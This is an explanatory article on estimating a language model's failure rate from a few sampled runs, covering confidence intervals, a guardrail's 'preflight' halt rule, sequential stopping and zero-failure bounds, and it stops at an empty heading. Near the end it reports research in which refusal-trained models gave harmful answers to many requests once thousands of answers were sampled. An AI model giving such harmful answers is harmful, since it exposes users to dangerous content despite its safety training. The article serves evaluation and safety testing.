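# Estimating a Failure Rate from a Few Sampled Model Runs: Confidence Bounds, Empirical Quantiles and Conformal Prediction

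## What do a few sampled runs estimate?

A large language model can handle a prompt well on one run and badly on the next. Before committing to a real run, an operator can run the model a few times on the prompt, check each result, and use the share of failures to decide whether to go ahead. Each trial run is a *draw*, and the run whose outcome matters is the *full run*. Estimating a proportion from a small sample is an old problem in statistics, and much of the theory is not specific to language models. But the eight draws in the main example below give little information, and people easily mistake the result for an answer to a different question.

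### Why runs on one prompt differ

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same prompt always gives the same text.

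A model run at temperature 0 often gives different answers to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* sampled 1,000 temperature-0 answers to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, then 992 placed his birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The cause was the load on the server, which affects how many users' requests are processed in one batch. The size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which token scores highest. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of addition, all 1,000 answers matched.

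Small differences matter more for agents, which are models that work in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on 500 software tasks. In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug, then wrote "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. It then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place in the first run, but searched the whole directory and solved the task in the second. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous instructions, tool errors and delays among the sources of variation from an agent's surroundings. Scores can vary widely as a result. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80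 on one run and 0.10 on another.

### Sampling first: the preflight design

Director-AI is an open-source guardrail, a program that sits between a language model and its users and checks the output for unsupported claims. Its maker, the ANULUM Institute in Switzerland, added a "trajectory preflight" in April 2026. ANULUM's *Agent Trajectory Preflight* justifies the feature by arguing that catching a bad prompt early saves the tokens, computing time and user attention that a failed answer would waste.

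A small model makes eight draws on the prompt, using random seeds 17 to 24. (A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so the same seed should lead to the same choices.) A checker scores each draw, and in the guide's example a draw fails if it scores below 0.6. The *halt rate* is the share of draws that fail. If it is below 0.25, the verdict is "proceed", and the real model runs with a checker that takes little compute. If it is at least 0.25 but below 0.50, the verdict is "warn", and the real model still runs but a more thorough checker reviews its output. If it is 0.50 or higher, the verdict is "halt", and the system refuses the request before the real model starts.

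Operators can change these thresholds. ANULUM suggests 0.10 and 0.25 for medical and financial uses, and 0.40 and 0.70 for creative ones. It also warns that eight draws require eight extra rounds of scoring, which is worthwhile for customer support or medicine but not for a demo.

ANULUM's *Trajectory Preflight*, a later addition, takes some account of uncertainty. The system halts when the observed halt rate crosses a risk threshold, 0.5 in the example. It escalates, meaning it passes the request to a stronger backend, when only an upper confidence bound crosses that threshold, or when there are fewer draws than a set minimum, eight by default. This is sensible, since a low failure rate in a tiny sample is weak evidence that the true rate is low. However, ANULUM does not document how it computes the bound, and different formulas can give quite different results at this sample size.

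This example illustrates the practice but isn't evidence that it works. A related Director-AI feature stops answers midway through, and ANULUM's *How Director-AI compares* acknowledges that it cannot yet tell hallucinated from correct text without a high rate of false halts. ANULUM's *Real-time LLM hallucination guardrail* reports that the default version of the checker reaches 75.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims. So a "failure" in the halt rate is a draw that the checker rejected, whether or not the draw was actually wrong.

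The fixed seeds let an investigator replay an old decision, provided that the sampling model gives the same output for the same seed. The Feynman experiment shows that this is not guaranteed on an ordinary server. A successful replay produces the same eight draws again, so it adds no new information about the prompt.

### An example with eight scores

Suppose that the eight draws on one prompt receive these scores, in ascending order:

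0.48, 0.55, 0.66, 0.69, 0.71, 0.74, 0.78, 0.82

The pass mark is 0.60, so two of the eight fail and the halt rate is 0.25, just enough for "warn" under the default thresholds. The system would refuse the request under the medical thresholds and proceed under the creative ones.

The halt rate describes these eight draws. The operator cares about the *failure probability*, the unknown share of runs on this prompt that would fail in the long run. Call it *p*. (Assume for now that the cheap model fails exactly as often as the real one.) The two numbers can differ a lot, because with eight draws the halt rate can only move in steps of 0.125. If the draws are independent, the binomial formula gives the chance of each verdict for any value of *p*:

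| Failures in eight | Verdict | Chance if *p* = 0.25 | Chance if *p* = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | proceed | 36.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 or 3 | warn | 51.9% | 32.8% |
| 4 or more | halt | 11.4% | 63.7% |

A prompt that fails exactly a quarter of the time therefore gets the "right" verdict only about half the time. With different seeds, it could easily have got "proceed".

### Failure probability, score distribution, next outcome

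The same eight scores can be used to estimate the failure probability or the whole distribution of scores on this prompt, or to predict the result of the one full run. Each of these uses requires a different kind of interval.

An interval here is a range that a rule computes from data. Its *coverage* is the probability, over many repetitions of the whole procedure, that the range contains the value it is meant to contain. If a forecaster gives a temperature range every evening, and the next day's high falls inside it on 90 days out of 100, the coverage is about 90%.

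A *confidence interval* is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity. A pollster who reports with 95% confidence that between 38% and 44% of voters support a measure is using a method whose ranges contain the true share in 95% of polls. The 95% describes the method, since any particular range either contains the true share or doesn't. The failure probability is also fixed but unknown, so we can estimate it with a confidence interval. When two of eight runs fail, the standard 95% intervals extend from under 10% to around 60%.

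The failure probability is only one feature of the score distribution, namely the share of scores that fall below 0.60. Two prompts can share that feature and still differ badly: one may fail by a hair and the other disastrously. *Quantiles* describe the rest of the distribution. A quantile is the value below which a chosen share of the scores lies, so the median is the 50% quantile. An *empirical quantile* is the same thing read off a sorted sample. In the example the sample median is 0.70, halfway between the fourth and fifth scores. (ANULUM reports the 2.5% and 97.5% empirical quantiles of the scores as its "CI", while noting that this is only a plain empirical band.)

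A true quantile is also a fixed quantity, so it can have a confidence interval. But an operator who wants the entire distribution needs a band that holds at every score at once, which is less precise than an interval at a single score. With eight draws, the standard 95% band, called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov band, extends about 0.45 above and below the observed share of draws below each score, stopping at 0 and 1. At the pass mark, where the observed share is 0.25, the band runs from 0 to about 0.70.

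The outcome of the full run is random, whereas *p* is fixed. Even an operator who knew that *p* was exactly 0.25 would not know whether this run would fail. The best guess would be "pass", which would be wrong one time in four, and further sampling would not improve on that.

The right range for the score of the full run is a *prediction interval*, which is meant to contain the next observation. It can be much wider than a confidence interval for the average. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 52 runs for each of six agent-model pairings, all on the same task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. One pairing had an average score of 0.7361, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7332 to 0.7389. Its single runs had a standard deviation of 0.0104. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, a range meant to catch the next run 95% of the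 time would run from about 0.715 to 0.757, about seven times as wide as the confidence interval. Four times as many runs would halve the width of the confidence interval but leave the spread of single runs about the same.

Predicting a new score from past draws relies on *exchangeability*. Observations are exchangeable if their joint distribution is the same in any order. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled deck are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, though they are not independent, since the ace of spades can't turn up twice. If the full run's score is exchangeable with the scores of the eight draws, and there are no ties, it is equally likely to hold any rank among the nine scores. The chance that it falls below all eight is therefore one in nine.

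An interval's coverage also depends heavily on its target. The range from the second-lowest score to the second-highest, 0.55 to 0.78, has about 93% coverage as a confidence interval for the median. It misses the true median only when at most one of the eight draws falls on one side of it, which has a probability of 18 in 256. As a prediction interval for the next score, the same range has only about 56% coverage, because it includes five of the nine places where that score could fall. Reporting "0.55 to 0.78, 93%" without naming the target could lead readers to expect a 93% chance that the next score will fall in that range.

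### One prompt or many

Two failures in eight can also come from drawing one run on each of eight prompts. Suppose six of those prompts never fail and two always do. The failure rate is again 0.25, but no prompt fails a quarter of the time. If the eight prompts were picked at random from a larger population, the count is evidence about the average failure rate in that population. The confidence interval is the same as before, but it is now for that average instead of one prompt's failure rate. Eight draws on a single prompt give almost no information about the average, because they sample only one prompt from the population.

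Published benchmark scores are nearly always averages over prompts, and an average can be steady even when results on individual tasks vary. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one coding agent that solved 34.4% of its tasks on average, a figure that moved by only about 1.5 percentage points from one pass through the benchmark to the next. They estimate that in five attempts the agent would solve 52.9% of the tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of the tasks would have a mix of successes and failures. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Neither is the probability of failure on the particular prompt an operator plans to use.

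Sampling more runs on that prompt does help estimate its failure probability, but it doesn't show which run will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the difference with two tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. The average success rate is 50%, which describes neither task well. A failure predictor can be scored by pairing every failed run with every successful one and finding the share of pairs in which the failed run got the higher risk, with ties counted as half. A predictor that assigns each run the failure rate of its task, using nothing about the run itself, scores 0.90, where guessing would score 0.50. But if both runs in a pair must come from the same task, every pair is a tie and the predictor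 scores 0.50.

A preflight halt rate can help an operator decide whether to attempt a prompt, which model to use and how much checking to do. But Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that to decide whether to stop a run already under way, the operator needs evidence from that run.

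## How uncertain is a failure rate from eight runs?

A halt rate of 0.25 in eight draws is compatible with a wide range of failure probabilities. A prompt that fails 10% of the time produces exactly two failures in about 15% of preflights, and a prompt that fails 60% of the time does so in about 4%. A confidence interval for the failure probability *p* contains the values that fit the observed count well enough. Statisticians disagree about how well a value must fit, and with only eight draws the choice of formula can change what happens to the request.

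### The binomial model

Suppose that every draw on the prompt fails with the same probability *p*, and that no draw affects another. Independent probabilities multiply, so any particular sequence of *k* failures and *n* − *k* passes has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. The halt rate ignores the order of the failures, so we multiply by the number of possible orders, C(n, k):

P(k failures in n draws) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

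Two failures can occur among eight draws in 28 ways. If *p* is 0.25, the chance of exactly two failures is 28 × 0.25² × 0.75⁶, or about 31%.

The halt rate varies around *p* from one set of draws to the next, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For *p* = 0.25 and eight draws, this is 0.153.

The model doesn't hold if the runs share something that affects the result. For example, if all eight use the same faulty search result, they may fail together, and the uncertainty is then larger than the formula gives.

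### Four intervals for two failures in eight

The textbook method is the *normal approximation*, or Wald interval. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The standard deviation of the halt rate depends on the unknown *p*, so the method plugs in the observed rate p̂ = k/n instead:

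p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

For two failures in eight runs, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval of 25% ± 30 percentage points, or −5% to 55%. A failure rate can't be negative, so the approximation is inaccurate here.

In 1927 E. B. Wilson avoided the plug-in step. His interval keeps a candidate *p* if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard deviations of it, using the standard deviation which that candidate implies. The limits are the values where |p̂ − p| = z√(p(1 − p)/n). Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in *p*, with these two solutions:

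(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z√n/(n + z²)) · √(p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n))

For two failures in eight runs, the formula gives 0.331 ± 0.260, or about 7% to 59%. The centre is above 0.25 because the formula in effect adds almost two imaginary failures and almost two imaginary passes to the data. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) describes a shortcut by Agresti and Coull that adds exactly two of each and then uses the normal formula, which gives 7% to 60%.

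Clopper and Pearson (1934) used the binomial formula itself instead of the bell curve. Their upper limit is the value of *p* at which the chance of two or fewer failures is 2.5%. That value is 65.1%, where the chances of zero, one and two failures are 0.02%, 0.33% and 2.15%. The lower limit is 3.2%, where the chance of two or more failures is 2.5%.

The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes which values of *p* are plausible before any draws, and updates it with the data to get a *posterior*. A convenient prior is the beta distribution, whose density is proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. Multiplying this by the binomial formula adds the number of failures to *a* and the number of passes to *b*. The uniform prior, which treats all values of *p* as equally likely, is Beta(1, 1), so two failures and six passes give Beta(3, 7). The middle 95% of that distribution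 runs from 7.5% to 60.0%. The Jeffreys prior, also common, is Beta(½, ½) and puts more weight near 0 and 1.

| Method | 1 failure in 8 | 2 failures in 8 | 4 failures in 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | −10.4% to 35.4% | −5.0% to 55.0% | 15.4% to 84.6% |
| Wilson | 2.2% to 47.1% | 7.1% to 59.1% | 21.5% to 78.5% |
| Beta posterior, uniform prior | 2.8% to 48.2% | 7.5% to 60.0% | 21.2% to 78.8% |
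| Beta posterior, Jeffreys prior | 1.4% to 45.4% | 5.6% to 59.2% | 19.9% to 80.1% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.3% to 52.7% | 3.2% to 65.1% | 15.7% to 84.3% |

Given the prior, *p* lies inside the Bayesian interval with 95% probability. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way. The operator can also answer their question directly from the posterior. With a uniform prior and two failures in eight runs, there is a 40% chance that *p* is below 0.25, a 51% chance that it is between 0.25 and 0.50, and a 9% chance that it is higher. A prior learned from past prompts could change these figures a lot.

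### Why two common intervals collapse

If no draw fails, p̂ is 0 and the normal formula gives 0 ± 0, an interval with no width, even though eight passes don't prove that the prompt never fails. A prompt that fails 10% of the time passes all eight draws in 43% of preflights. If every draw fails, the interval likewise shrinks to a single point at 1.

The *bootstrap* has the same problem. It creates thousands of artificial samples by picking eight results at random from the observed eight, with repeats allowed, and takes the middle 95% of their failure rates. If all eight draws passed, every artificial sample also contains eight passes. More resampling doesn't help, because the original sample contains no failure to pick. (With two failures in eight, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 62.5%.)

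Since there are only nine possible counts, anyone can work out the exact coverage of a nominal 95% interval. For a given *p*, add up the probabilities of the counts whose intervals contain it:

| True failure probability | Normal approximation | Wilson or uniform prior | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14.9% | 85.1% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | 56.5% | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.25 | 87.3% | 97.3% | 99.6% |
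| 0.50 | 93.0% | 93.0% | 99.2% |

The normal interval is worst for prompts that rarely fail, which are the ones an operator most wants to recognise. A larger sample does not always improve its coverage. Brown and colleagues calculate that for *p* = 0.5, coverage is 95.1% with 17 draws but only 91.9% with 40. For *p* = 0.005, it climbs to 94.5% at 591 draws and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The number of failures can only be a whole number, so one extra draw can shift the interval for a fairly common count just enough to exclude the true *p*.

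### What simulations of AI evaluations found

Many AI evaluations report normal intervals anyway. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well these intervals perform on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution, then simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. For each dataset, they computed several kinds of interval and checked whether each contained the true rate.

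The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate much less often than their stated level when the datasets were small. Even with 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and uniform-prior intervals came close to the stated level at every size, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, and show the same failures on real results from a 20-question test in which agents spell out words using 26 tools, one per letter. Some normal intervals on that test extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had zero width.

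This design favours the Bayesian interval, because the true rates came from the distribution it assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with true rates clustered around 50%, around 83% and around 17%. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide, but the problem shrank fairly quickly as the datasets grew.

They also simulated questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so the answers are not independent. Each cluster had its own success rate, which varied around the overall rate that the intervals were meant to contain. The standard correction adds the correlations within clusters to the normal formula, but on small datasets its intervals still contained the overall rate less often than they should. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage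 at every dataset size.

Clusters matter for a preflight if an operator pools draws from several prompts. If the operator takes two draws on each of four prompts, and both draws on a prompt always agree, the eight results provide only four independent pieces of evidence about the average failure rate. Every interval in the table above would then be too narrow.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports a larger comparison, run to choose the default methods for evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations. Its pass/fail simulations used twelve true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets in each setting. Nominal 95% normal and bootstrap intervals both covered the true rate only 69% of the time with 15 results and about 80% with 30. Wilson intervals covered it 95.6% of the time with 15 results and 95.9% with 30, and Jeffreys intervals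 96.3% and 95.0%. Clopper–Pearson intervals covered it 98.6% of the time with 15 results.

These averages weight extreme rates heavily, since seven of the twelve rates are within ten percentage points of 0 or 100%. When Arawjo instead took random subsets of real benchmark results, the normal interval did better, with 85% coverage from 15 results, compared with 96% for Wilson. He also reports coverage in each method's worst setting: 17% for the normal and bootstrap intervals, 89% for Jeffreys, 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper–Pearson.

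The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it would not analyse a preflight of eight draws. Arawjo describes the cut-off as "loosely informed" by the simulations, which showed that false positives are hardest to control at around that size without losing the ability to detect real differences. This problem mainly affects comparisons between models. A Wilson interval for eight draws is still legitimate, and a width of 52 percentage points shows how little information the draws provide.

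### A guarantee or a good average

Clopper–Pearson is the only one of these intervals that guarantees at least 95% coverage for every possible *p*. Brown and colleagues nevertheless call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of up to 40, unless the user insists on the guarantee. With eight draws, its actual coverage is around 99% for all four failure probabilities in the coverage table, which is more than the 95% the user asked for. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) derives formulas for the extra width and the extra observations that the guarantee requires. In the running example, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 62 percentage points wide, compared with 52 for Wilson. The operator would need 12 draws instead of eight to narrow it to 52 points at the same halt rate.

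The case for Clopper–Pearson is that good average coverage can hide poor coverage at particular failure rates. Wilson intervals have this problem close to 0. Brown and colleagues show that for *p* near 0.18/n, their coverage approaches 83.8% as the sample grows. With eight draws, that *p* corresponds to a prompt that fails about 2% of the time. If the prompt fails once in those eight draws, the Wilson interval starts at 2.2% and just misses the true rate.

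But that error makes the prompt look riskier than it is, which is fairly harmless in a safety check. The dangerous error is an upper limit below the true failure probability, which a 95% interval should produce at most 2.5% of the time. For a prompt that fails half the time, Wilson's upper limit is too low in 3.5% of preflights, and Clopper–Pearson's in 0.4%. Wilson seems the better default for describing a halt rate, while Clopper–Pearson makes sense where a missed failure would be very serious or a regulator wants a guarantee for every prompt.

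### What the preflight cut-offs get wrong

Director-AI's main preflight rule uses no interval, only the cut-offs at two and four failures in eight. If we call a verdict wrong when knowing *p* exactly would have led to a different one, the binomial formula gives the error rates:

| True failure probability | Proceed | Warn | Halt | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.3% | 18.2% | 0.5% | 18.7% |
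| 0.25 | 36.7% | 51.9% | 11.4% | 48.1% |
| 0.30 | 25.5% | 55.1% | 19.4% | 44.9% |
| 0.50 | 3.5% | 32.8% | 63.7% | 36.3% |
| 0.70 | 0.1% | 5.7% | 94.2% | 5.8% |

The errors have different consequences. When a prompt with a 10% failure probability gets a warning, the operator runs a more thorough check of the output. A prompt with a 30% failure probability gets "halt" in about one preflight in five, and the user then loses an answer that would probably have been fine.

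Eight draws also measure the halt rate too coarsely for the stricter medical thresholds, 0.10 and 0.25. The smallest rate above zero is 0.125, so a threshold of 0.10 has the same effect as one of 0.01, because a single failure crosses either. A prompt that fails 5% of the time would get a warning in 28% of preflights and a refusal in 6%.

Director-AI's later rule, which escalates when an upper confidence bound crosses 0.5, does depend on the choice of interval. If one of the eight draws fails, the system escalates under Clopper–Pearson, whose upper limit is 52.7%, but not under Wilson, whose upper limit is 47.1%. Under Clopper–Pearson, only a preflight with no failures avoids escalation or a halt.

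For a prompt that fails 10% of the time, the Clopper–Pearson rule escalates or halts in 57% of preflights, and the Wilson rule in 19%. But Clopper–Pearson catches more bad prompts, passing one that fails half the time in only 0.4% of preflights, compared with 3.5% for Wilson. Operators make this tradeoff unknowingly if they haven't checked which formula their software uses.

A "95% upper confidence bound" is ambiguous even when the method is known to be Clopper–Pearson, because it can be one-sided or the upper end of a two-sided interval. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, but an escalation rule uses only the upper end. A one-sided 95% bound allows the full 5% error there, which lowers the limit for one failure in eight to 47.1%, so the system no longer escalates. The new limit matches the Wilson limit only by coincidence.

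ANULUM calls the default of eight draws "enough for a useful halt-rate estimate" but gives no error rate. Eight draws are enough for rough sorting, since a prompt that fails 10% of the time is almost never refused and one that fails 70% of the time almost never gets "proceed".

Eight draws give a poor estimate of the failure probability. Getting an interval of about ten percentage points either side of 0.25 takes roughly 70 draws. Putting a prompt with a 30% failure probability in the "warn" band nine times out of ten takes about 120, because 0.30 is so close to the cut-off at 0.25. More draws would not help much for a prompt exactly on a cut-off, because its measured halt rate would still fall on each side about half the time.

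### Drawing until the answer looks clear

An operator who sees a borderline result may want to run a few more draws. More data is useful, but choosing when to stop based on the results changes the error rate. The simplest case is repeating the whole preflight with new seeds until it gives "proceed". A prompt that fails 30% of the time has a 26% chance of getting "proceed" on one attempt and a 59% chance of getting it at least once in three attempts.

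Keeping all the draws and adding more is less crude but has the same flaw. For example, an operator might make eight draws from a prompt that fails exactly half the time, compute a 95% Wilson interval, and stop if it excludes 0.5. Otherwise the operator adds one draw and checks again, up to 24 draws. The first interval has a 7.0% chance of wrongly excluding 0.5, but the chance that at least one interval does so by the 24th draw is 17.6%.

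Switching to Clopper–Pearson reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The chance of a wrong exclusion rises from 0.8% to 10.0% by the 24th draw, twice the nominal 5%. The guarantee covers one sample size fixed in advance, and each extra check adds another chance to exclude the true value. With no limit on the number of draws, an interval of this kind is certain to exclude the true value eventually. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) calls peeking at the data to choose the sample size a well-known form of "p-hacking", meaning analysis choices that produce a false positive.

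The Bayesian posterior depends only on the counts of failures and passes, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it, and its probabilities remain correct for someone who accepts the prior. But repeated checking reduces the coverage of its credible interval for a particular *p*, just as it does for the Wilson interval.

A *confidence sequence* solves the problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value together with a stated probability. The difference is easiest to see in symbols, where Cₙ is the interval after *n* draws and α is the permitted error:

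Ordinary interval: for every n, P(p is in Cₙ) ≥ 1 − α

Confidence sequence: P(p is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − α

*Confidence Horizons* (2026) identifies the position of "for every n" as the key difference. In the second line it is inside the probability, so the chance that any of the intervals is ever wrong is at most 5%. The operator can therefore check after every draw and stop for any reason. *Universal Inference* (2019) adds that the overlap of all the intervals so far is also a valid confidence sequence, so later draws never have to widen the range.

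*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) applies this to pass/fail data. A tester keeps drawing until the whole interval is below some low failure rate or above some high one, then declares a result. The declaration can be false only if the interval missed the true *p* at some point, which has a probability of at most α. The same argument applies to a preflight that stops once the whole interval is below 0.25 or above 0.50.

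A simple way to build a confidence sequence is to divide the permitted chance of error among the sample sizes. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) uses a version in which sample size *n* gets the share 6/(π²n²). These shares add up to 1 over all *n*, so the total chance of error stays within the limit. The resulting bound is much looser when *n* is small. If the total is 5%, a sample size of eight gets only about 0.05%, which raises the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit for two failures in eight from 60% to 83%.

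Much of that loss of precision is avoidable, since 92% of the permitted error goes to the first seven draws, when the operator doesn't intend to stop. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) gives methods that let the user control how the width shrinks as data arrive and concentrate precision where it is most useful. The 2021 work on asymptotic confidence sequences extends the bell-curve approach to repeated checking, but it relies on a large-sample approximation that is a poor fit for eight draws.

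An operator who plans the checks in advance can get a tighter upper limit. With three checks, after 8, 16 and 24 draws, dividing the 5% equally gives each check 1.7%, and the upper limit for two failures in eight is then 68%. *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials* (2017) derives the best stopping rule for a beta prior. Under that rule, the tester collects a minimum number of results before considering whether to stop, and finishes by a fixed maximum. In the paper's numerical comparisons, the rule did better overall than the best fixed sample size.

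## What do zero failures show?

If all eight draws pass, the halt rate is 0 and Director-AI's preflight returns "proceed" under any of the suggested thresholds. But a prompt that fails one time in five passes all eight draws in 17% of preflights. Eight passes only put an upper limit on the failure probability, and that limit is still high.

### The bound from a clean record

The chance that *n* independent draws all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as *p* rises. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is exactly 5%:

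(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When none of eight draws fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on *p* is 31.2%. If the true *p* were higher, at least one of the eight draws would fail in more than 95% of preflights.

The *rule of three* approximates the bound as 3/n. It comes from taking logarithms of the first equation, which gives n · ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and then replacing ln(1 − p) with −p, which is close to it when *p* is small.

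| Clean draws | Exact 95% bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31.2% | 37.5% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 9.4% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 4.7% |

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the shortcut to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, but only for samples of more than 30 patients. With eight draws, it gives an upper bound of 3/8, or 37.5%, which is higher than 95% confidence requires. A prompt that fails 37.5% of the time passes all eight draws in only 2.3% of preflights, so the bound has 97.7% confidence. The error is on the safe side, but the exact formula is hardly more work.

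The same formula works for an event an operator hopes to see. In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer "I don't know" when none of 16 sampled answers is correct. They point out that the model might still be able to answer the question, since 16 wrong answers only put an upper bound of 17% on its success rate.

Solving for *n* instead gives the number of draws without a failure needed to rule out a given failure probability with 95% confidence. Ruling out 10% takes 29 draws, 1% takes 299, and 0.1% takes 2,995. Ruling out 25%, the default cut-off for a warning, takes 11, so an eight-draw preflight can't show at that confidence level that a prompt belongs in the "proceed" band, even if every draw passes.

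The bound assumes that the operator fixed the number of draws and the pass mark in advance. In the running example the lowest score is 0.48, so lowering the pass mark from 0.60 to 0.45 after seeing the scores would turn both failures into passes, but the bound for zero failures would not be valid. It is also invalid if the operator counts only the draws since the last failure, because a prompt that fails 10% of the time will eventually produce 29 passes in a row, on average after about 200 draws.

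*Bellman Language Models* (2026) uses the rule to decide when to stop collecting data from an agent's conversations. If 150 conversations in a row reach no new kind of decision, at most about 2% of future conversations should reach one. According to the paper, the 95% level is only approximate if someone checks after every conversation, and the count must restart when the mix of tasks changes.

### What the rule of succession assumes

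Laplace's *rule of succession* gives a best guess rather than an upper bound. After *k* failures in *n* draws, it estimates the chance that the next draw fails as (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no failures in eight draws, the estimate is one in ten.

The rule's estimate is the mean of the Bayesian posterior under a uniform prior. Before the first draw, that prior assigns a 50% probability to the prompt failing more than half the time, which is very pessimistic for a model that handles most prompts well. It also assigns zero probability to the prompt never failing.

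With no failures in the data, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior gives a 5.6% chance that the next draw fails, about half of Laplace's figure. Their 95% upper limits are 20.8% and 28.3%, respectively. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* uses such conflicts to argue for priors that contain real information. Suppose past prompts had failure probabilities that followed a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a mean of 5%. After eight clean draws, the estimate for this prompt would be 3.6% and the upper limit 10.5%. These lower figures would depend mostly on the past prompts, so they would be unreliable if this prompt is unlike them.

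The same article warns that an upper bound can give misleading results when used as an estimate in a later calculation. For example, using 31.2% as the failure rate gives a 95% chance of at least one failure in the next eight runs. The uniform prior gives 47%, because it also accounts for all the lower values of *p*.

### What a small risk becomes over many runs

If runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *m* runs is

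1 − (1 − p)^m

Suppose an operator has made 299 clean draws and so ruled out a failure probability above 1%, and then runs the prompt 50 times a day. If *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one failure on the first day is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. Over five days it is 92%.

To promise at most a 5% chance of any failure in 100 runs, the operator must show that *p* is below 0.051%, which takes 5,841 clean draws. A clean record is very weak evidence about an equally long period of use. If *p* equals the 95% upper bound from *n* clean draws, the chance of another *n* runs without a failure is exactly 5%.

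This chance is different from the expected number of failures, which is *m* times *p*. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That makes one harmful answer a day on average, but the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%. A footnote in the paper equates the two, which is a good approximation only when the expected number is well below one.

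Repeated sampling finds many failures that testing one answer per request misses. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

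But the checker's mistakes also accumulate. If a checker wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, and the model answers each request 10,000 times, the checker will flag at least one answer to about 63% of requests even if every answer is harmless. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their automated judge can make mistakes, and even a very small error rate could account for much of the rise.

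*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) found the same pattern with fewer samples. For each of four models, a smaller share of about 90 safety prompts had no observed failures after 100 draws per prompt than after three. The formula predicts this, since a prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 94% chance of passing all three draws but only a 13% chance of passing all 100. Broadwater suggests that estimates settle after 20 to 50 draws, but if a prompt has no failures in 50 draws, the upper bound on its failure rate is still 5.8%.

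### When progress survives a failure

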